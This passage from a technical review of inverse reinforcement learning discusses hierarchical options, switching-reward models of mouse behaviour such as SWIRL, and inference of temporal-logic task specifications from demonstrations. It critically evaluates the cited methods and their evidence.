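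Other work confirms that a wrong model of the person can badly distort the inferred reward. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inference suffered far more when the observer wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when the person was irrational and the observer modelled this correctly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers an observer who is wrong about what the person could have chosen. In the most extreme case, the observer updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) is somewhat more reassuring. It shows that small biases designed by an adversary can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but that under reasonable assumptions this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

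### The cost of finishing what one starts

Since the driver can always choose single steps, having the routine would not make her worse off if she planned perfectly. But an agent that can choose only among routines, and has to finish each one, may do worse, because chance can push it off course halfway through a routine when another would now be better.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, divide the loss from having to finish each routine into two parts. In their grid example, each step has a reward of −1. An agent that has to finish its routines, and plans accordingly, has an expected total of −12. If it keeps the same rules for choosing routines but can choose again at every step, the total rises to −11. If it also replans to take full advantage of being able to switch, the total rises to −8. An agent that uses the replanned rules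 but still has to finish every routine has the lowest total, −14.

Liu and Jing want to train better agents, but their example also matters for IRL. An observer who assumed that the committed agent could change its plan at every step would have to explain four extra steps, and might well infer that the agent liked the places where it spent them. The observer therefore has to know which routines an agent has and whether it can interrupt them.

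### A simulated taxi and real Wikipedia players

Cundy and Filan first tested their method on a simulated taxi in a five-by-five grid. The driver collects a passenger at one of four landmarks and receives a reward of 20 for dropping them at the right destination. Each move normally carries a penalty of 1, but up to five cells can be entered without penalty, and the observer has to find out which. The driver's routines lead to cells next to the landmarks rather than to the landmarks themselves, so they are useful for the task but not perfectly suited to it.

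When the observer knew the routines, Cundy and Filan's method continued to assign high probability to the true reward as the number of observed trips rose to five. The flat method assigned it less and less probability. More data of the same kind would not help the flat method, because it would keep counting each detour as evidence of a preference.

In a second test, the observer did not know the routines. Cundy and Filan gave it only a prior with equal weight on every set of up to three routines. Each routine led directly to one of 16 cells near the landmarks. After five trips, with the correct β, the hierarchical method assigned a probability of 0.55 to the true reward, and the flat method assigned less than 0.03.

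This prior gives the observer a lot of information, although the paper describes it as weak. It allows only 697 sets of routines, all of the right general kind, and leaves out the nine cells in the middle of the grid. The taxi problem has 500 states and six actions, so an observer who didn't know what a routine looks like would have to consider 6⁵⁰⁰ deterministic policies, before considering where each one starts and stops. The simulated driver also planned exactly as the method assumes.

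Real people may not plan this way, so Cundy and Filan turned to Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia page to another in as few clicks as possible. The observer sees the first few clicks and has to pick the target from two candidates, the true one and a random page equally far from the player's current page. Guessing at random would be right half the time.

In the hierarchical model, players had routines for reaching the pages that appeared most often in the training games, such as "United States" and "Europe". This model was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the flat model. It did about as well as an earlier method based on the similarity of the pages' text, but not as well as the best method with hand-made features. The fit was best with about 150 routines, a β of 0.4 for choices among them and a fixed β of 3 within each. This suggests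 that players are quite unreliable in general but can find their way to familiar topics.

A gain of four points is modest, but it is encouraging because it comes from human players. The gain is weaker evidence that the players had these particular routines, because Cundy and Filan chose the destinations by popularity, and a player who favours pages with many links would also tend to pass through them. Cundy and Filan also left out every game in which someone pressed the "back" button, because where that button leads depends on the pages the player has already visited.

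### Whether a routine explains the coffee errand

A routine as Cundy and Filan define it cannot produce the whole coffee errand in the corridor, because its policy depends only on the current cell. If it goes left from the middle cell the first time, it will also go left the second time.

A routine that starts at the coffee machine and ends in the office comes closer, because the agent passes through the middle cell without making a new choice there. But an agent that prefers going left from the middle cell has no reason to prefer this routine to stepping back and choosing again, so if it is Boltzmann-rational, it will pick the routine at most half the time. An agent that prefers going right will usually not fetch the coffee at all. The errand therefore has a probability of at most a half on any morning, whatever the Markov reward. That is twice the limit without the routine, but the probability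 of ten such mornings in a row would still be less than one in a thousand.

A fixed script of "left, back, right" would explain the errand completely. But the agent would have to remember its place in the script, so the explanation would still require memory, now inside the routine.

### Finding the steps of a task

Other methods try to find the structure of a task in the demonstrations. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, look for places where the movement changes. They assume that during each stage of a task the movement approximately follows one linear rule,

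$$x_{t+1}=A_i x_t+\text{noise},$$

where x_t describes the situation at time t, and that a new stage brings a new matrix A_i. Their algorithm sorts short stretches of movement into groups and marks each point where a demonstration passes from one group to another. It then clusters these points across demonstrations by place and time, and each cluster becomes a subgoal.

The next step is to extend the state with a record of the subgoals reached so far. The subgoals come in a fixed order, so the record needs only k + 1 possible values for k subgoals and doesn't have to hold the whole history. Krishnan and colleagues then apply maximum-entropy IRL to the extended state, so the reward can depend on progress as well as position. The record serves the same purpose as the single bit in the corridor example, but here the algorithm finds the events that change it.

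One of their tests closely resembles the coffee errand. Two goals lie on either side of a narrow passage, and the second gives a reward only after the agent has visited the first. Without a record of progress, the learner did badly in the passage, where the right direction depends on whether it has reached the first goal. The learner completed the task in the right order when it used subgoals learned from five demonstrations.

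In a harder test, a simulated car had to park between two others without being able to sense its own speed. At the same position it might need to pull forward or reverse, depending on the stage of the manoeuvre. After 2,000 practice runs, a learner with the subgoals parked successfully 86% of the time, and the baseline less than 10%. When the car could sense its speed, the learner with the subgoals succeeded 93% of the time after 1,250 runs, and the baseline 60%.

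Subgoals can also slow a learner down. Krishnan and colleagues built a maze with only one route to the exit, which ordinary IRL essentially reveals. The learner with subgoals took 60% longer than the one using ordinary IRL.

None of this shows that the demonstrator thought in terms of these stages. Krishnan and colleagues start with a true reward that they already know, usually success or failure, and look for intermediate rewards that make it easier to learn from. A car has to stop before it reverses, whatever its driver is thinking, so a change in movement may only reflect how cars work. A driver may also pass from one mental step to the next without any visible change. The method also requires every demonstration to reach the same subgoals in the same order, so it suits parking better than tasks like shopping, where the order can vary.

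A later version, sequential windowed IRL, shares the abbreviation SWIRL with an unrelated method for switching rewards. It can learn from states without the demonstrator's actions. During each stage, the learner gets more reward as it approaches the next subgoal, with the most weight given to the features that varied least in the demonstrations. The method found four stages in 15 demonstrations of a surgical robot flattening a piece of gauze: reaching for the gauze, grasping it, lifting it and straightening it. The evidence for the method is again how well the robot learned, although a person might well describe the task in the same way. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) describes this family of methods as learning first the sequence, then the rewards and then the policy.

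### Giving each option its own reward

Methods that learn a reward for each option differ in where the options come from. The easiest approach is to ask the demonstrator. In *SPLASH!* (2025), the designers define options such as "attack" and "defend" in advance, and demonstrators choose among them at every time step instead of controlling the vehicle directly. The record then contains the options themselves, so the observer doesn't have to divide the behavior into segments. But demonstrators can express only the options that the designers defined.

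Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019), in *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also start with known options and demonstrations that label the option in use at each step. If the expert's behaviour is optimal, a small change to an option's policy or stopping rule cannot raise the expected reward. Hwang and colleagues find the action values that meet this condition and convert them into candidate rewards. They then favour the combination of these for which the expected reward falls most sharply when the expert's behaviour changes.

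Each option has its own reward and so can have its own shaping potential, which makes the reward more ambiguous than in an ordinary MDP. Hwang and colleagues judge their rewards mainly by how much they help a learner. In a grid of four rooms, their reward led to faster learning than the original reward or the one from maximum-entropy IRL. It also helped when they moved the goal elsewhere in the same room, while the maximum-entropy reward did not.

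Hwang and colleagues conclude that the recovered rewards explain the expert's behaviour and its underlying hierarchical structure. The claim about structure is too strong. The hierarchy was correct because they had used it to produce the demonstrations. In the four rooms, an algorithm had discovered the options earlier, and in a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, they wrote the two options by hand.

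*oIRL* (Venuto, Chakravorty and colleagues, 2020) does not require the expert's options to be known. The method trains a learner with a chosen number of options, and each option has a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. The learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. When the demonstrations have no option labels, the method uses the learner's own rule for choosing options to estimate which option the expert was following.

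Venuto and colleagues wanted policies that would still work in a changed environment. They trained the learner on a simulated four-legged "ant" and then lengthened all the ant's legs or shortened one. In two maze tasks, they moved an opening or a barrier. The table gives the average reward after each change. Adversarial IRL is the comparison method without options, and the last column is for a learner trained on the true reward.

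| Changed task | No options | Two options | Four options | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer legs | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| One short leg | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Lava crossing | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Flower maze | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Options usually helped, but all the learners performed well below what was possible with the true reward. The best number of options was two for the ant with longer legs and four for the ant with one short leg, although both learners had studied the same expert. If the options were the expert's own, the best number should not depend on how the ant's legs were later changed. The demonstrations also came from an optimal policy for the original ant, and such a policy needs no options.

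Venuto and colleagues also argue that each option's learned reward converges to the true reward plus a constant. If so, the options are different ways for the learner to pursue one reward, not separate desires, and the division between them need not match any division in the expert's own planning.

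## Goals that switch during behaviour

An agent's reward may also change while the observer is watching. For example, a thirsty mouse runs to a water spout, drinks, and sets off for home. An observer who assumes one fixed reward function has to explain both trips with it. Several methods instead assume that the mouse has a few reward functions and follows one at a time. The observer then has to infer the reward functions and when the mouse switches between them.

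In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) present one such method for studying animals, SWIRL ("switching IRL"). They call it the first IRL model with history-dependent rewards, although an earlier method by Krishnan and colleagues, also called SWIRL, already let the reward depend on the subgoals reached so far.

### Hidden modes

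In SWIRL, the agent is always in one of a few hidden modes, and each mode z has its own reward function r_z. The agent switches modes at random, with a probability P(z′ | z, s) that depends on its current mode and location. For example, a mouse in "water" mode might be likely to switch to "home" mode at the spout but unlikely to switch elsewhere. The reward and policy within a mode can also depend on the last few locations. A reward that depends on the current and previous locations can be higher for arriving at the spout than for staying there.

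Either feature can explain the coffee errand. Suppose the agent has a coffee mode and an office mode, and switches from the first to the second whenever it reaches the machine. It will then complete the errand every morning. If its chance of leaving coffee mode were the same everywhere, it could still do so in the three-cell corridor by always switching after one step. But if the machine were five steps away, the agent would have to stay in coffee mode until it arrived and switch then. For any fixed chance of switching, the probability of this is at most about 8%, so the errand would fail on most mornings.

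An agent with a single mode could also complete the errand if it remembered the previous cell. It would set off to the left, and on the way back it would keep going right because it had just come from the left.

Within each mode, SWIRL's agent plans as if the mode will last forever. In coffee mode, it therefore ignores where the office is, whereas an agent with a reward machine plans the whole errand from the start.

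### Estimating the modes and the rewards together

Ke and colleagues have to infer both the mouse's mode at each step and the rewards in each mode. They could apply ordinary IRL to each mode's steps separately if they knew the modes. Knowing the rewards would also let them infer the modes. They therefore use expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating the modes and estimating the rewards. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of search to infer a forager's beliefs.

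Each round starts by computing a policy for every mode from the current guess at its reward. The algorithm repeats the update

$$Q_z(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ r_z(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q_z(s',a')/\alpha}\Big],$$

where s includes whatever history the mode uses. The logarithm is a soft version of taking the best next action. The agent's choices are then Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1/α.

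Next, the algorithm estimates how probable each mode was at each step, given the whole record. Suppose a mouse at a junction turns towards the spout, which it does 90% of the time in water mode and 30% of the time in home mode. If both modes were equally likely beforehand, the turn raises the probability of water mode to 75%. Suppose the mouse stays in the same mode from one step to the next 95% of the time. If it turns towards the spout again at the next junction, where the same percentages apply, the probability that it was in water mode at the first junction rises to 89%. The forward-backward algorithm makes this calculation efficiently for a record of any length, using one pass from the start and one from the end.

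Finally, the algorithm adjusts each mode's reward to increase

$$\sum_t P(z_t=z\mid \text{record})\ \log\pi_z(a_t\mid s_t,s_{t-1},\dots).$$

So the mouse's first turn counts with a weight of 0.89 towards the water reward and 0.11 towards the home reward. The algorithm also adjusts the switching probabilities to fit the estimated mode changes, then starts another round.

Because the search can stop at a local maximum, Ke and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points and kept the ten results that best fitted the training data. They also had to choose the number of modes, the length of the history and the discount factor themselves.

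Ke and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated agent that alternated between a home and a water port in a five-by-five grid. In water mode, the agent received a reward for arriving at the port and for leaving it, but not for staying. When fitted to 200 runs of 500 steps each, every version with two modes predicted new behaviour better than the version with a single reward. Only the versions with location-dependent switching reliably identified the agent's mode, and only the full model, which also included history, recovered the rewards accurately. The agent had been built to match the full model, so this mainly shows that the fitting works. Performance remained reasonable when they scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions.

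### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

The main experiment uses recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Ten mice on restricted water moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. One end node had a spout that gave water at most once every 90 seconds. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps, fitted their models to 80% of them and tested the models on the rest.

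With three modes, SWIRL found one reward map that favoured the spout, one that favoured the entrance, and one that favoured the rest of the maze. Ke and colleagues named the corresponding modes water, home and explore. The algorithm was not given the locations of the spout or the entrance, yet in the test data, visits to the spout consistently came at the end of a water segment.

Both location-dependent switching and history improved the predictions. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) later reported a held-out log-likelihood of −0.73 for the full model with two locations of history. If this is an average per step, the model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 48%. In their tests, a model with a single reward scored −0.87, or 42%, and guessing at random among the four actions would give 25%.

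In the water mode, Ke and colleagues infer a reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 1.0 for arriving at the spout, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. They interpret this to mean that the mice want to leave after drinking, since the spout will be dry for the next 90 seconds.

Potential shaping makes these numbers hard to interpret. With Ke and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, a potential of 0.9 at the spout and 0 elsewhere changes the three rewards to about 1.86, 0.66 and 0. A mouse with these rewards would behave identically but get no reward for leaving. Under both sets of rewards, stepping away and coming back is better than staying for two steps, and by the same amount. The fit therefore supports the claim that the mouse gains from making a fresh visit, but not that it finds leaving rewarding in itself.

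A simpler possible explanation for some of the gain from history is the mouse's tendency to keep running in the same direction, which doesn't require a reward that depends on history. A mouse running through a maze seldom turns round, but a model needs the previous node as well as the current one to represent its direction. None of Ke and colleagues' comparison models isolates this tendency.

### Mice with nothing to find

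Ke and colleagues also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena. Earlier software had divided the animals' movements into short "syllables" such as grooming and sniffing. Ke and colleagues used 159 recordings of 300 syllables each and kept only the nine most common. The state was the current syllable, and the action was the choice of the next one. They settled on five modes because more did not improve the predictions.

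Here the history term made the predictions worse. Ke and colleagues suggest this happened because they had merged consecutive repeats of a syllable, so one step could last much longer than another. They also think the result suggests that the behaviour is Markov. But if the merging hid an effect of history, the result is only weak evidence that there was none.

All versions of SWIRL outperformed a standard model of animal behaviour that has modes but no rewards, and learns only how often one syllable follows another in each mode. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour. But in this setting, rewards don't expand the range of behaviour a mode can express. SWIRL's agent will exactly reproduce any table of probabilities if the reward for each change of syllable is α times the logarithm of its probability. SWIRL's better predictions probably reflect how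 the two methods learn from limited data.

The recordings also included dopamine levels, which offer a check that doesn't depend on behaviour. In two of the five modes, the reward map correlated with average changes in dopamine, at 0.32 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, and potential shaping could raise or lower them by changing the map without changing the predicted behaviour.

One mode was more common early in the recordings and gave high rewards for starting to walk or run. Another was more common near the end and gave much lower rewards for this. Earlier work had found that mice become slower and less active over a recording, so these two modes may describe how lively the mouse is rather than what it wants.

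### Other models of changing goals

SWIRL builds on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015). That paper addresses an open question from early work on IRL, which is whether an observer can find rewards that each explain part of an agent's behaviour when no single reward explains all of it. In its model, each reward function stands for an intention, and the chance of switching between intentions depends on the current state. The model is SWIRL without the history term. When the observer can see features that influence switching, the model uses them to predict switches in places the expert never visited. It can also divide a record of behaviour into its most likely segments, so that an analyst can see where the expert switched and investigate why.

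Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a driver who plans to take the highway to lunch but changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Their model treats each route as a separate intention. But a driver who always disliked both delays and tolls would also change route after learning about the toll. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their problem doesn't reduce to ordinary IRL, because the agent often doesn't know about features such as tolls until it reaches them. That is a good reason to use separate intentions to predict the driver's route, but the driver's preferences may have stayed the same throughout.

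In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) use a simpler model in which the chance of switching depends only on the current mode. Their contribution is a faster way to find each mode's reward. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. If the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the rewards follow from a set of linear equations, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem again after each small change to the reward.

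Dynamic IRL, which Ashwood, Jha and Pillow introduced in 2022, has no separate modes. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the reward at time t is a mixture of a few "goal maps",

$$r_t(s)=\sum_k w_k(t)\,u_k(s),$$

where u_k(s) is the value of place s according to map k. Each weight w_k(t) changes by a small random amount at every step. A mouse can therefore be mostly thirsty and slightly tired, and its thirst can fade gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also lets the weights in the reward vary over time. It computes them from weights on recurring patterns of behaviour, and checks the resulting rewards only in discrete environments.

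| Method | Reward at any moment | What switching depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One of a fixed set | Current mode and state |
| Dynamic IRL | A mixture of goal maps | No switches, since the weights drift |
| Zhu and colleagues | One of a fixed set | Current mode only |
| Ke and colleagues | One of a fixed set, each with a short memory | Current mode and state |
| Sheng and colleagues | One of a fixed set | The record so far |

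Zhu and colleagues found that their method predicted the labyrinth mice better than dynamic IRL did, and concluded that a mouse's goals probably change in steps rather than smoothly. The evidence for this is mixed. In a simulation, their method already beat dynamic IRL when both had only one goal, so at least part of its advantage came from how it finds rewards. The simulated agent was also designed to switch abruptly. With the real mice, adding modes improved their method's predictions much more than adding goal maps improved dynamic IRL's, which is better evidence that goals change in steps.

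Averaging over trajectories can make sudden switches look gradual. Every switch in Zhu and colleagues' model is sudden, but when they averaged the estimated modes over 200 trajectories, the probability of the "thirsty" mode fell gradually because different mice, or the same mouse on different trips, had switched at different times.

### Whether a mode is a drive

The water mode plausibly reflects thirst. The best evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who analysed a second group of mice whose water had not been restricted. Using two modes for each group, they labelled the restricted mice's modes "thirsty" and "tired", and the unrestricted mice's modes "exploring" and "tired". The unrestricted mice had no water mode, as expected if that mode reflects thirst.

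However, the same kind of model finds modes that are clearly not drives. Zhu and colleagues applied theirs to nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout after a mouse had chosen correctly often enough. In one mode, the mice stayed after a reward and switched after a failure. In another, they stayed after a reward but chose at random after a failure. In the third, they switched sides regardless of the outcome. The mice presumably wanted water in all three, so these modes look more like strategies or degrees of attention than different goals.

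A mode can also be a stage of one task. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people controlling a robot arm. With four modes, the method separated approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and making small adjustments. Someone who picks up a cup to move it has the same goal through all of these stages.

The labyrinth mice may be doing something similar. Because the spout gives water only once every 90 seconds, a mouse that wants only water has a good reason to leave after drinking and come back later. The locations in Ke and colleagues' model don't show how long ago the mouse last drank, so a model with one unchanging goal would also have to track that time. The model's predictions kept improving as the researchers extended the history from two locations to three and four. The researchers suggest that the mice didn't know the whole maze and relied on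 a longer memory to find their way. But a longer history also shows whether the mouse has just been to the spout, which a mouse waiting for more water would need to remember.

### How many modes there are

Researchers have chosen either two or three modes for the water-restricted mice. Zhu and colleagues chose two, using a score that penalises extra parameters. Ke and colleagues tried two to five and found that predictive performance levelled off at four. The fourth mode mostly split exploration into two modes with similar reward maps, so they reported three for simplicity. Trips to the spout and trips back to the entrance appear as modes in both analyses, which suggests they are real patterns in the behaviour. The "explore" mode is more doubtful, because it could absorb any behaviour that fits neither of the other two.

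The difference may also come from how the researchers prepared the data. According to Ke and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues used similar trajectories of only 20 steps, which would have left out much of the wandering in the longer recordings.

Sheng and colleagues use a small recurrent neural network to decide which mode the mouse is in. The network summarises everything that has happened so far, so it can represent gradual causes of switching, such as growing fatigue. They tested this by simulating an agent that became more likely to give up each time it ran into a barrier. Their method recovered the value of giving up somewhat better than Zhu and colleagues' method did, with an average error of 5.60 compared with 6.12. For the agent's original goal, the errors were 2.40 and 2.51, but a method with only one reward had a lower error of 2.06.

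On the labyrinth mice, they report a held-out log-likelihood of −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. This comparison may make their method look better than it is, because in these experiments the network's input at each step includes the mouse's action at that step, which the model has to predict. For example, if a mouse turned left or right at random and the model had one mode for each direction, the network could use each turn to choose the matching mode, and the model would seem to predict the random turns perfectly.

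The same problem would make extra modes look useful even if the mouse didn't have them. Sheng and colleagues chose three modes for the labyrinth partly because they saw the score level off from four onwards, but it kept rising:

| Number of modes | Labyrinth mice | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
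| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

They acknowledge that adding modes keeps improving the score but breaks the behaviour into fragments that nobody can name. For the robot arm, they stopped at four modes because with five or more the segments became too short to interpret. For the mice, they also added penalties for rapid switching, which partly explain the long, tidy segments.

In preliminary experiments, Sheng and colleagues tried a version in which the current mode also influenced the next one. It predicted behaviour about as well, but its reward maps were harder to interpret, so they kept the version with clearer maps. That choice is sensible if the aim is to describe the behaviour, but it makes the ease of naming the modes weak evidence that the mice have them.

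## Inferring tasks as yes-or-no rules over whole histories

An apparent change of goal may be one stage of a longer task. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a task with a specification, a single yes-or-no rule about the complete sequence of states and actions. The reward is 1 if the sequence satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The observer has to infer the rule from demonstrations.

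The running example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It has to recharge on a yellow tile without ever touching a red one, which is lava. If it steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and has to dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. Reaching a yellow tile is therefore a mistake if the robot is still wet. Judging a run by the drying rule requires two bits of memory: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has already recharged while wet.

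### Why numerical rewards do badly here

A Markov reward on tiles can't express the drying rule, for the same reason it couldn't express the coffee errand. Adding the two bits to the state would fix this, but the observer doesn't know in advance which bits the task needs. Keeping the whole history instead would make the number of states grow exponentially with the length of the run.

Numerical rewards can also fail when no memory is involved. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and the drying tiles and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward did the task correctly. When they removed one recharge tile, a robot maximising the same reward went through the lava.

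A simplified version shows what went wrong. Suppose recharging is worth 1 and ends the run, and touching lava carries a penalty c. The robot can reach one recharge tile safely in four steps, or another in three steps by crossing lava on the second step. The safe route is worth 0.69⁴, or 0.227, and the shortcut is worth 0.329 − 0.476c. Demonstrations of the safe route therefore show only that c is at least 0.21. Now suppose the tile at the end of the safe route disappears, and the only safe way to the other tile takes eight steps. That route is worth 0.051, so the robot will avoid the lava only if c is at least 0.58. A penalty of 0.3 would fit every demonstration, but a robot trained with it would cross the lava after this change.

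With a yes-or-no rule, any run that touches lava earns 0, so the robot prefers any safe route that fits in the time allowed, however long. Such rules are also easy to combine. A robot that must satisfy two rules receives the smaller of the two rewards, which is 1 only if it satisfies both. If the observer added two numerical rewards instead, the robot's behaviour would depend on their relative sizes and on the discount factor.

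A yes-or-no reward is simple, but it treats all failures alike. A robot that has slipped into the lava can no longer earn any reward, so a model based on the rule predicts that it will move at random from then on. A person in that position would probably get out quickly and still try to recharge. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), which a later section covers, allows rewards with more than two values.

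### Comparing the demonstrator with random moves

Every demonstration satisfies the rule "do anything", so counting successes is not enough to find the right rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, p, with the share of runs that would satisfy it if the robot chose its actions at random, q. They use the maximum-entropy model, which assumes as little as possible about the demonstrator beyond a success rate of p. Compared with random action, this model makes every successful run p/q times as likely and every failed run (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. The average logarithm of these factors over the demonstrations is the rule's score:

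$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The score is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One more nat per demonstration makes each demonstration about 2.7 times as likely.

| Demonstrations that satisfy the rule | Random runs that satisfy it | Score per demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 4.61 |
| 90% | 1% | 3.82 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

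A demanding rule that the demonstrator sometimes breaks can therefore score much higher than an easy rule the demonstrator always keeps. With ten demonstrations and equal prior probabilities, a rule scoring 3.82 is about 40 trillion times as probable as one scoring 0.69. The formula would also give a high score to a rule that the demonstrator breaks unusually often, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set the score to zero whenever p is below q.

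The coffee errand matches the third row. In the corridor, an agent that moves at random visits the coffee machine before the office half the time, so the rule "coffee before the office" scores 0.69. The rule "coffee exactly once, then the office" holds in a quarter of random runs and scores 1.39. Over ten identical mornings, the record is 1,024 times as likely under the stricter rule. Because the reward is not discounted, an agent following the looser rule would have no reason to hurry, and under the model it would go back for a second coffee half the time.

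The preference for strict rules can favor a rule that only restates the demonstrations. Suppose the observer has five different demonstrations of ten steps each, in a grid with four directions and no slipping. The rule "follow one of these five paths" fits them all, and random moves satisfy it about five times in a million, so it scores 12.3 even though it is useless as a description of the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid such rules by considering only a fixed list of candidates.

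*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) also infers rules from behaviour, using a "violation cost". According to Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, this method compares how often an optimal agent and a random agent would break each rule, and is slow even for an MDP with two states and two actions.

### Searching 930 rules

The candidates are written in a form of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about sequences of events. LTL combines facts about a single moment, such as "the robot is on a red tile", with "and", "not" and operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always not red" forbids the robot from entering red tiles, which are lava, and "eventually yellow" requires it to reach a yellow tile, where it recharges, at least once.

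Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the backward-looking operators "historically" (at every moment so far), "once" (at some moment so far) and "since". They start from the four colours and allow only short formulas of a few types, such as "historically, if this then that". After they removed rules that no run could satisfy, 930 candidates remained.

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a rule is quick, but calculating how often random runs satisfy it took 0.4 seconds on average. The search therefore uses the fact that some rules imply others. A robot that never touches water also satisfies the drying rule, so random runs satisfy "never touch water" no more often than the drying rule. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter rule must score at least as high, so the algorithm can skip the other.

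The algorithm checks the candidate rules from strict to loose. It calculates a rule's random success rate only when more demonstrations satisfy that rule than satisfy any of the stricter rules directly before it. In the experiment, it needed 172 of these calculations instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds.

The robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and a person gave it five demonstrations to convey the extra requirement. The highest-scoring rule was exactly the drying rule, under which a robot that is on a yellow tile and has ever been on a blue one must have been on a brown one since it was last on blue. At least one demonstration must have gone through the water, because otherwise "never touch water" would have scored higher.

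The score and the search worked together, but under favourable conditions. The robot started with two thirds of the task specified, its sensors reported the four colours that mattered, and the correct rule was on the list.

### Demonstrators who slip

The score depends only on whether each demonstration succeeded, not on what the demonstrator was trying to do, which is a problem when outcomes are partly random. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of a robot that heads for a yellow tile, is blown off course by the wind, corrects its path and runs out of time. A person watching would easily guess the task, although the robot never completed it. The older model ranked the true task below two of its parts, and ranked all three below the hypothesis that the robot had no task.

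Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace the older model with one based on causal entropy, which Djeumou and colleagues also used, so that the predicted action depends only on what has already happened. The value at the end of a run is θ if the run satisfied the rule and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works backwards from these final values to compute the value of every action after every possible history, and the robot chooses actions with Boltzmann probabilities. The algorithm sets θ so that the predicted success rate matches the observed one. With this model, the failed demonstration was more than three times as likely under the true task as under either of its parts or under no task.

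Working backwards through every history would take exponentially long, but many histories leave the robot on the same tile, at the same time, with the same requirements still to meet. The algorithm merges these histories and skips decisions that no longer affect the outcome. The resulting diagram grows only in proportion to the length of the run. The full task in the next experiment needed 577 nodes.

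In that experiment, a demonstrator tried six times to get the robot to recharge within ten steps. One attempt failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time, and the algorithm was given no label marking the failure. The table gives the log-likelihood of the six demonstrations under each rule, relative to random moves.

| Rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
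| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The full task scores clearly highest, but two of its three parts score worse than no rule on their own. An observer who tested each part separately would have rejected both. The older score could never have been negative, because it ignores how the robot moved. The score used here takes the movements into account, and a robot that cared only about avoiding lava would have had no reason to head for a recharge tile.

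### Building a rule instead of choosing one

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open which rules to test and what prior probability to give each one. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses both questions. It searches over finite automata rather than a fixed list of candidates. These automata move from node to node as they read events, then accept or reject the run at the end. Such an automaton works like a reward machine that gives a reward only once, at the end of the run.

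The method repeats three steps. It first picks a small automaton that agrees with its current list of accepted and rejected runs, which is empty at the start. It then calculates how the robot would behave under that automaton and looks for a point where the demonstrations are surprising. Finally, it looks for a run that would make the demonstrations less surprising if reclassified, and adds that run to the list with its new label.

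For example, suppose the current automaton requires the robot only to recharge and avoid lava. In the demonstration, the robot slips into water and then detours to a brown tile, which is surprising because going directly to the yellow tile would have been quicker. The method provisionally labels the direct route a failure. The smallest automata that reject the direct route and accept the detour include ones that require drying off.

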